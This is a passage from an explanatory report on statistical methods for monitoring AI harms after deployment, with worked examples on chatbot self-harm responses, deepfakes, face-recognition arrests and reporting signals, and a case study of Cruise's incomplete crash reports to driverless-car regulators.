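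Mengesha and colleagues did not classify the trend in wrongful arrests after false face-recognition matches because the data were incomplete. The AI Incident Database had six entries on such arrests for 2022, covering six arrests, and six for 2024, covering anywhere from 15 to 71. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face-recognition searches up to April 2023, but nobody publishes a total for state and local police, who run most of the searches. A regulator who wants to measure the trend would need to demand that total from the police.

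### The five possible outcomes

| Outcome | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate the causes urgently and consider new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching, because a safeguard could fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed and find out why they fare worse |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |
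| Unclassifiable | Unclear or flat | Unclear or flat | Collect better data |

These labels describe only the direction of the harm rate. A receding harm may still injure thousands of people, and total harm can grow while the label is "mitigating". That word also suggests that safeguards are working, which the method does not test. The rate could fall simply because lower-risk people had started using the product.

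When the method calculates probabilities, it labels both flat and unclear trends "unclassifiable". If use of a product doubled and its harm rate verifiably stayed the same, the result would still be "unclassifiable". An analyst should report such a trend as flat.

### The self-harm example, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues found no complete count of these conversations, so they built one from tier 2 sources:

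1. Estimate the number of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. For January 2024, 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. For December 2025, the estimate is 243 million.
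2. Estimate the exposure. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and added up by month, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. Estimate the share of bad responses. From OpenAI's test results, the researchers took this to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
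4. Multiply. The result is about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure therefore tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. The harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, so the label is "mitigating".

The figure for December 2025 looks too high. It nearly equals the 249 million American adults who use the internet, so it must count many people more than once, such as those who use two chatbots.

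Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, bad responses would have peaked at roughly 650,000 in July and dropped to about 130,000 in December. A regulator looking at the annual figures would see harm growing while the monthly figures were falling steeply.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation

The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, *u*. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means that the true number has a 95% chance of lying between 2 million and 8 million. A computer then draws thousands of possible values for each estimate:

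*simulated value = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) ÷ 1.96*

*Z* is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a factor of 2, σ is 0.354, so *Z* = 1 raises 4 million to 5.7 million.

For the self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues chose rough factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. In one draw, conversations might rise from 4.4 million to 11 million and bad responses from 2 million to 5.5 million. The rate rises from 45% to 50%, so the draw counts as escalating. In another, conversations might rise from 3.8 million to 12.5 million and bad responses from 2.6 million to 3.5 million. The rate drops from 68% to 28%, so the draw counts as mitigating. A change of less than about 5% counts as flat.

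With the rounded figures above, the rate falls in 82.3% of draws, rises in 13.5% and stays flat in the rest. Exposure rises in nearly all draws. As a cautious adjustment, the method then subtracts the smaller share from the larger, leaving 68.8%. It splits this between mitigating and escalating in the original proportions, giving 59.1% and 9.7%, and labels everything else unclassifiable. The published results are almost the same, at 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

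The 58.6% weight is deliberately conservative. The simulated chance that the harm rate fell is about 82%, and a regulator should see both numbers.

The simulation is flawed because it draws harm and exposure independently. In about 11% of draws for 2024, bad responses outnumber conversations, even though a bad response can only occur within a conversation. Simulating the share of bad responses directly and keeping it between 0% and 100% would be better.

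### How much of the fall is an assumption

A more serious problem is that the uncertainty factors allow for error around each estimate but not for a mistaken assumption behind all of them. The method calculates harm by multiplying conversations by an assumed share of bad responses, so dividing harm by conversations returns that share. The user figures affect the harm rate only through the weight they give each month. About 45% of the 2025 conversations fell before August, 20% in August and September, and 35% later. Averaging 60%, 20% and 8% with those weights gives about a third. The fall in the harm rate therefore comes from OpenAI's test scores, averaged over the year and applied to every company.

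Those scores come from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 responded as desired in 77% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations before an update in October 2025 and in 91% after it. It warns that error rates in such tests are "not representative of average production traffic". *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found a wide gap between tests and real use for a chatbot designed for mental health support. In tests on suicide and self-harm, its failure rate ranged from 0.4% to about 11%. Clinicians also reviewed the flagged cases from 20,000 real conversations. They found no one at risk of suicide who had not received crisis resources, but three mentions of self-harm had not triggered a crisis response. The lead author works for the company Slingshot AI, and the tests and the real conversations used different definitions of failure. Even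 so, a true bad-response rate of 60% across all chatbots seems unlikely.

The estimated trend can be right even if the estimated harm rates are wrong. If every version of ChatGPT gave a tenth as many bad responses in real use as in tests, both yearly totals would shrink by 90%, but the harm rate would still fall by almost half. This holds only if the ratio between real use and tests stays constant. Results from Anthropic show that the measured improvement can depend on the test. Its model Claude Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately to 2.8% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 44% of longer test conversations. For the newer Opus 4.5, the figures were 1.4% and 14%, so the rate fell by half on the first test and by about two thirds on the second.

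The assumed improvement in October, from 20% bad responses to 8%, has reasonable support. OpenAI estimated that bad responses fell by 65% in real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows failures falling from 19.5% to 11% on requests for self-harm instructions and from 12.6% to 6.7% on messages about intent to self-harm.

The evidence for the larger improvement in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, is much weaker. The assumed figures imply that bad responses fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the October version, but clinicians who compared those two models found a reduction of 52%. An outside test suggests that the August version was worse than GPT-4o. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. According to Futurism, the testers were the Center for Countering Digital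 Hate, a campaign group, and GPT-5 complied with some requests that GPT-4o had refused. A difference of 11 answers could be due to chance, but the result hardly fits the assumed fall in bad responses from 60% to 20%.

Other companies' chatbots are the largest unknown. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many users of Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, have such conversations. Companion apps, which let users talk to invented characters, are smaller but popular with teenagers, and the characters tend to agree with the user. The table below uses the same method and uncertainty factors with different assumptions about 2025. It keeps the 12 million conversations and the 60% rate for 2024, and assumes ChatGPT has 60% of users.

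| Assumption about 2025 | Bad responses | Harm rate | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot improved as OpenAI's scores suggest | 4.0 million | 33% | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Only ChatGPT improved | 5.3 million | 44% | 29% | 59% | 12% |
| Only ChatGPT improved, only in October, and by 52% | 6.4 million | 53% | 9% | 84% | 7% |
| No chatbot improved | 7.2 million | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

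"Probably improving, by an unknown amount" is a fairer verdict than "mitigating", because nobody has shown that the whole industry kept pace with OpenAI. If only ChatGPT improved, "unclassifiable" becomes the most likely outcome, but that assumption is probably too pessimistic because Anthropic's models improved as well.

A regulator could replace most of this guesswork with data by requiring each large provider to count such conversations every quarter and have clinicians grade a random 1,000 of them by a common standard. If 10% of the responses were bad, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The standard would have to stay fixed for the results to show a trend. OpenAI warns that its own future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

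### Six phases borrowed from public health

Abraham and colleagues classify a type of harm by its stage of development, much as health authorities describe an epidemic. The stage reflects both how high the harm rate is and whether it is rising.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate, with no sustained growth |
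| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working. A regulator could simply monitor harms in the first two phases and investigate those that are expanding rapidly or are endemic without controls.

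The researchers recommend that a panel of experts choose the phase, with statistics as one input. This is sensible, since their automatic rules failed when tested against California's collision reports.

### The deepfake study

Abraham and colleagues also tried the approach on deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, for which no official record exists. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025, and proceeded in four steps:

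1. They counted incidents by month and raised the most recent counts to allow for late reports.
2. As a stand-in for exposure, they used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use.
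3. A statistical model predicted each month's incidents from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curve over time. The gap between the actual and predicted numbers was the "excess risk".
4. An algorithm looked for dates at which the average excess risk changed.

The main change came in March 2022, before the raw counts surged in 2023. For the remaining 43 months, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The researchers concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic and unmitigated.

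GitHub stars on deepfake projects are a very weak measure of exposure. They don't show how many people use a project or how many deepfakes each user makes. The index also excludes commercial apps, and publicity can attract stars without adding victims. The number of deepfakes in circulation, or of people they target, would be a much closer measure of the opportunity for harm.

The weakness affects the results. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the study, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the star index had also grown. Under one version of the six-phase rules, those months count as "rare, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether risk had returned to normal or the index had just grown faster than the incidents.

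The date of the break is also uncertain. In the study's checks, it moved to September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023, depending on the settings. The model's predictions include a curve over time, which absorbs much of any steady growth in harm. The excess risk therefore measures departures from that curve and can't show how dangerous deepfakes were overall.

The study also compared excess risk in the three months before and after 22 events, most of them laws, platform rules or international agreements.

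| Event | Change in excess risk (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest, December 2019 | +1.77 | Yes |
| TikTok's policy update, August 2020 | −1.78 | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | +0.44 | No |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | No |

Abraham and colleagues infer that platform rules can suppress deepfakes, while broad laws and declarations can't reach scattered, anonymous users. These figures are poor evidence for that, though it may be true. In 2020 the database recorded about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the six months around TikTok's update would normally contain one or two, and a single news story could produce the apparent effect. The contest to detect fakes also seems to have done almost exactly as much harm as TikTok's policy did good, which is hard to believe.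 Most of the AI Act's duties did not yet apply when it entered into force.

The study's forecasts are no more reliable, since three models predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. A regulator can safely conclude that reports of deepfake harm have risen greatly since 2022, but not that harm per deepfake has risen or that platform rules work better than laws.

### Why deliberate attacks resist the method

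Both methods assume that someone records exposure, as companies do when they log the miles their driverless cars travel. Attackers don't report their attempts, and a target who deletes a fake message rarely tells anyone, so the analyst may see some of the successful attacks but almost none of the failed ones.

Cyberattacks on financial firms illustrate this. Mengesha and colleagues used annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon to ask how many AI-assisted attacks on large firms led to data breaches. Recorded breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 in a year, but those known to involve large organisations fell from 117 to 50. The figures for large organisations are unreliable because Verizon did not know the size of most victims. Among large organisations, 87% of recorded incidents were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. Attackers are unlikely to succeed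 that often. Firms probably call in outside investigators mainly after a breach, so most failed attacks never enter the data. The reports also don't show which attackers used AI.

The harm rate for investment scams that use deepfakes can rise or fall depending on which measure of exposure is the denominator. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults online, 249 million, barely changes, so dividing by it gives an increase from 19 to 29 complaints per 100,000 people. But if the number of scam attempts had tripled, say from 10 million to 30 million, complaints per 10,000 attempts would have halved, from 48 to 24, which would mean that people had become better at spotting each scam even though more of them lost money.

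Regulators should use the rate per person to measure how much danger the public faces, and the rate per attempt to measure whether defences work. Neither rate is reliable here, because only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and older surveys suggest that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public authority or consumer body.

Attackers also respond to results: if a new kind of deepfake fools more people, criminals will use it more, and if banks start to block it, criminals will switch to something else. Exposure and the harm rate therefore influence each other, whereas the miles a car drives don't depend on how often it crashes. The best available remedy is to count the attempts that organisations can detect. Banks could report the payments they stop, phone companies the calls they block, and AI providers the accounts they close for fraud. These counts would still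 miss many attacks, and they would rise whenever detection improved, so each organisation should also report any change in its detection methods.

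## Finding a warning in incoming reports and estimating what is missing

Calculating a harm rate requires a measure of exposure, but regulators often have only reports of harm. Drug regulators face this problem because reports of side effects arrive without a count of the people who took the medicine. They therefore look for a signal, a pattern in the reports that justifies an investigation but does not prove a cause. Many harms are also never reported, but analysts can sometimes estimate how many.

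### Comparing one product's reports with all the others

Without exposure data, analysts can use reports about other products as a baseline for comparison. Suppose a regulator has received 200 reports about one chatbot and 4,000 about all others.

| | Reports that mention self-harm | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 3,900 | 4,000 |

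The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of self-harm reports in the two rows:

*PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.15 ÷ 0.025 = 6*

Self-harm is six times as common among reports on this chatbot as among reports on the others. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains the reasoning behind this comparison for medicines. Reports on other medicines reflect how often an event happens to patients anyway, so if a medicine causes the event, the event should make up a larger share of that medicine's reports.

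A high ratio can also arise by chance, especially when there are few reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common rule for raising a signal, which requires at least three reports (some analysts require five) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Here the interval runs from 4.1 to 8.8, so the chatbot easily meets this rule. To reduce false alarms, the European Medicines Agency prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a high ratio cut-off could hide harms that a product makes only slightly more common.

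The PRR depends partly on how many reports a chatbot receives about other problems, so a PRR of 6 doesn't mean that the chatbot is six times as dangerous. Suppose 100 of its 200 reports are only about slow replies. If the company had fixed the delays earlier, those reports would not exist, and self-harm would feature in 30 of the remaining 100. The PRR would then be 12, even though the chatbot would have harmed the same number of people.

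Comparing a product with others is also less reliable for AI than for medicines. The comparison works if most of the other products do not cause the harm, but many chatbots run on the same few models. If a fault in a shared model raised the self-harm share to 15% for every product, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no signal. Medicines have a similar problem when several brands contain the same drug, and European regulators generally monitor reports by active substance. An AI regulator should likewise group reports by underlying model, and compare chatbots with other kinds of software as well as with one another.

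A ratio calculated from all past reports changes slowly after an update, so the regulator should also calculate one from only the reports received since the update. Suppose a chatbot has 2,000 old reports, 50 of which mention self-harm, and a ratio of 1. After a bad update, it receives 100 new reports, 30 of them about self-harm. The overall ratio rises only to 1.5, while the ratio for the new reports alone is 12.

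### When a lawsuit produces the signal

Publicity could have produced the ratio of 6 without any change in the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot had 175 reports last month, five of which mentioned self-harm, for a ratio of 1.1. Then a family sues the company, the case is on television, and 25 other families report self-harm from the past two years. Now 30 of 200 reports mention self-harm, and the ratio is 6. The new reports may all be true, but the ratio is misleading because families whose relatives used other chatbots had no similar prompt to report.

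Publicity about a product in general distorts the ratio less. If it doubled every kind of report on this chatbot, from 5 in 175 to 10 in 350, the ratio would stay the same.

Lawsuits have heavily distorted drug data. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* examined reports linking the acne drug to inflammatory bowel disease and found a reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the PRR, of 579. But legal professionals had submitted 85% of the 5,278 reports, and most dated from 2009 to 2014, when patients were suing the manufacturers. *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Gupta, Ray and colleagues, 2025) found no increased risk using a cohort study, which follows groups of patients instead of counting reports.

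Litigation can also exaggerate a signal that remains after analysts adjust for the lawsuits. For the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil and bone death outside the jaw, *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* found an odds ratio of 157.9 in all reports and 6.33 in those from health professionals. Removing only the reports labelled as coming from lawyers is not enough, because many people report as ordinary consumers after lawyers encourage them to.

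For chatbots, keeping only professionals' reports would probably discard too much, since users and their families are the ones who see the conversations. Sorting the reports by the date of the harm would be better. If the harms in the 25 new cases are spread evenly over two years, the surge is more likely due to the lawsuit than to a recent fault.

### Testing whether one group reports too often

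The PRR compares products, but a regulator may also want to know whether one product harms some of its users more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for this. It requires each group's share of the users, but not the total number of users or any other product. The test asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject the first of these statements in favour of the second:

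- *share of reports ≤ β × share of users*
- *share of reports > β × share of users*

The regulator chooses β, the excess it will tolerate. If shift workers make up 10% of the people the benefits agency's fraud software screens, and β is 2, the alarm sounds only when there is convincing evidence that they submit more than 20% of the complaints.

A group can file too many complaints because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that the group files at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the average person. The group's risk of harm is then at least β ÷ *b* times the average. If the test raises an alarm at β = 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, shift workers face at least 1.4 times the average risk. But if a union has urged them to complain and *b* is 2, the minimum falls to 0.875, so their risk could be below average. *b* can't be estimated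 from the reports, so someone has to defend a value for it. In its basic form, the test also assumes that reports arrive independently and from a stable mix of people, and a union campaign would violate these assumptions too.

The test's main advantage is that analysts can check it after every report. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if an analyst runs it once. If the analyst reruns it every Monday on all the reports received so far, the shift workers' share has 52 chances a year to be high enough by luck to trigger an alarm. The results are not independent, because the data overlap, but the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is still about 30%. If the checks never stopped, a false alarm would eventually be practically certain.

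One version that Dai and colleagues tested works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new complaint will come from a shift worker. Under one possible set of odds, the stake is multiplied by 1.4 if it does and by 0.9 if it doesn't. When shift workers submit exactly 20% of complaints, each bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. A series of fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20, however often the analyst checks, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

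If shift workers actually submit 40% of complaints, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 40 complaints on average. An analyst who watches 20 groups at once must wait for a stake to reach 400, which takes about twice as long. The real method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

Dai and colleagues ran the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2 and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst-affected group.

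This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew to check for myocarditis. Even without vaccination, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so doctors could use the alarm to identify the right group but not to conclude that the vaccine was the cause.

Detection was harder in their other example, mortgage refusals. Using 2019 data on applications to three large US lenders, they simulated complaints and looked for groups that lenders often refused despite healthy finances. When applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports at β = 1.2 and more than 16,000 at β = 1.8. A faster, approximate version could be badly wrong. In one simulation where applicants in the worst financial health complained most, it raised the alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times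 the average risk. Dai and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which their method allows without increasing false alarms.

Few AI products will attract hundreds of complaints to a regulator, so harm to a small group could go unnoticed for years. When there are fewer complaints, it may be enough to group similar ones and read them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a project called SCRIBE that does this with clinicians' feedback, to find types of error that may affect patients' safety. This method offers no statistical guarantee, but its results can justify questioning the provider.

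### How much harm can hide behind a clean record?

Suppose a hospital has used a chatbot 10,000 times without a single injury. The true risk need not be zero. If each use carries a risk *p*, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

*95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n*

For 10,000 uses, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chain of clinics that handled 400,000 consultations a year would injure 120 people a year. Our chatbot company forecast one bleed per 100,000 consultations. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below that, it would need about 300,000 consultations without a bleed.

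The formula holds only if the uses are independent and somebody would have noticed every injury. If the hospital would learn of only one injury in ten, the limit rises to 30 in 10,000. The uses are not independent if 100 patients each asked the same question 100 times. The evidence is then closer to what 100 uses would provide, and the limit is closer to 3%. A provider that cites a record of no injuries should therefore have to state how it would have found out about one.

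### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

When harms have occurred but many are missing from the records, two overlapping lists can help. Suppose lawyers' files contain 120 wrongful arrests after false face-recognition matches, an internal police review contains 80, and 24 arrests appear in both. The police review found 24 of the lawyers' 120 cases, or 20%. If it found 20% of all cases, its 80 cases imply a total of 400:

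*estimated total = 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400*

The two lists together contain 176 different arrests, so about 224 are missing from both. Chance affects this estimate too, so the total could plausibly be from about 300 to 500.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an arrest on one list is no more likely than any other arrest to be on the second. Two lists built from the same news coverage are not independent. Both include the shocking arrests and miss the less newsworthy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both of these lists came from the press, 400 would at best be an estimate of the arrests that the press covered. If the press covered one in four arrests, the true total would be 1,600.

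Public incident databases, which depend heavily on news, are therefore poorly suited to this method. The most extreme case would be comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker built on it. All 1,460 incidents are in both, so the formula gives a total of 1,460, wrongly implying that no AI incident has gone unrecorded.

The estimate can also be too high. If lawyers mostly see people who spent weeks in jail, while the police review mostly covers people released within hours, the two lists will overlap too little. Missed matches inflate the estimate too. If an analyst failed to recognise eight of the 24 shared arrests because names or dates differed, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600. Both lists have to use the same definition, place and period. A third list from another source, such as court records, helps an analyst check whether the first two are independent.

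### From a signal to a finding

Most signals do not lead to new safety advice. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which covers the EU's database of suspected side effects. The agency closed 74.4% of them for lack of evidence and was still reviewing 14.6% at the end of the year. Only 33, or 2.7%, reached its safety committee. The committee assessed 60 signals in total, including cases from national authorities, and 26 led to new advice for patients and doctors. An AI regulator that published every high ratio as a warning would probably be wrong most of the time.

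The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out how to evaluate a signal. It allows urgent protective measures before the assessment is complete. It also defines a "refuted" signal as one for which assessors cannot establish a cause at that point, which is weaker than proof of safety. Adapted to the chatbot with a ratio of 6, the work has five steps:

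1. Check for duplicates. A relative, a clinic and a lawyer may all report the same death. The agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025. Suppose the 30 self-harm reports concern only 18 people. Without the 12 extra reports, the share is 18 of 188 and the ratio falls to 3.8. The analyst has to clean the other chatbots' reports in the same way to keep the comparison fair.
2. Read the cases. The analyst checks whether the conversation came before the harm, what the chatbot wrote and whether a transcript exists. Suppose six of the 18 people had used the chatbot only for homework. That leaves 12.
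3. Look for other causes. These include the lawsuit, a new complaint button and a change in who uses the chatbot. Sorted by the date of the harm, nine of the 12 cases turn out to have followed an update in April.
4. Obtain exposure data. The company discloses that its chatbot has had 1 million conversations about self-harm since the update, compared with 2 million in the period that produced the other three cases. The rate of known cases rose from 1.5 to 9 per million. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce so uneven a split only about once in 260 times. But families may report recent harm more readily than old harm, so the update is still only a suspect.
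5. Investigate. Doctors can rarely repeat a patient's reaction safely, but investigators can send the same messages to the old and new versions of a chatbot, many times each because the answers vary. If the old version gives a dangerous reply 4% of the time and the new one 12%, the update made the chatbot worse. The regulator can then order a repair without having to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death.

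## How monitoring has shaped rules for driverless cars and medical devices

US regulators of road vehicles and medical devices already receive compulsory reports about AI products, and can order companies to stop using or selling them. The monitoring data are better for driverless cars, because crashes are easy to notice and companies know how far their cars have travelled. Reports on medical AI are much harder to use, and go into a system that the US designed for older kinds of equipment.

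### What driverless-car companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test and deploy driverless cars there.

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), even a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice of a crash, so the company can't wait to verify the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million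 for a related series of violations.

This version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025 and gives companies five days to report a severe crash, up from one. They also no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car, nobody is hurt and the damage is minor, generally below $1,000. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall after that date even if the cars drove no better.

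The order's biggest gap is the lack of data on exposure. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the data, explains that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone. For driver assistance systems, even the crash counts are hard to compare. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data will hear about more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, so its cars can look more dangerous merely because it has better information.

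California has long collected mileage, but its older rules required companies to report it only for testing. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A crash rate based on test miles alone would leave out much of the driving.

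The DMV adopted broader rules in April 2026 and is phasing them in.

| | Federal order, as amended in 2025 | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes | Report within five days | Report in the federal format, even if the federal order lapses |
| Less severe crashes | Monthly, for automated driving only | Report in the federal format |
| Events without a crash | No duty to report | Stranded cars, system failures and breaches of traffic law, plus hard braking during tests |
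| Exposure | No duty to report | Miles travelled, in testing and commercial service |

Specific failures led to two of the new duties. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, and NHTSA investigated whether one company's cars were braking too hard. Companies must now report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.

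The duty to report stranded cars has a similar origin. The DMV used to learn of them only from social media and the news. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. But they must report a stranded car only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips, so many of the 1,593 stops might not count under the new definition.

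The California DMV also gained powers short of revoking a permit, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also demand information about risky behaviour before a crash occurs, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

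Another new reporting channel looks weaker. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the company has to pass the notice to the DMV. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no specific penalty.

### What Cruise left out of its reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

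More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The company planned to show officials a video and let it "speak for itself".

| Who was told | What Cruise provided | What Cruise left out |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call on 3 October in which the dragging did not play, and a copy of the full video later that day | The dragging, in the call and in the written reports of 3 and 11 October |
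| California DMV | A video call on 3 October with connection problems | Any spoken mention of the dragging |
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video on 3 October, which played properly | Nothing once officials asked, since Cruise confirmed what they had seen |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call on 3 October, then written answers and the full video on 19 October | The dragging, in both the call and the written answers |

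The city officials replayed the video as many as six times and noticed for themselves that the car had moved again. The DMV said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

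Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to report its vehicles and miles by postal code every 90 days. The settlement gave NHTSA exposure data from Cruise that the agency's general order doesn't require any company to report. Cruise never regained its driverless permit in California, and GM later closed the robotaxi service.

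Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no evidence that any employee had intended to mislead regulators. The firm had interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

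Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A company-commissioned investigation can still be an excellent source of dates and documents, but regulators should not rely on it to judge the company's intent.

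The case also shows a weakness in relying on written reports. A reader of Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA would have concluded that the car hit the woman and stopped. The written record stayed wrong for a month, even though NHTSA had the video within a day. Regulators should require the full recording with every report of a serious crash and make sure someone watches it.

A single crash showed that Cruise's software could keep driving with a person trapped under the car, a fault that every car running the same software could share. The DMV could therefore reasonably act without waiting for a second case, even though one crash was far too little data to estimate how often Cruise's cars injured people.

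### Waymo's low crash rate and the freeway ban

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars up to June 2026 and found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. Before relying on such a figure, a regulator should find out who did the analysis, which human drivers it used for comparison and which roads it covered.

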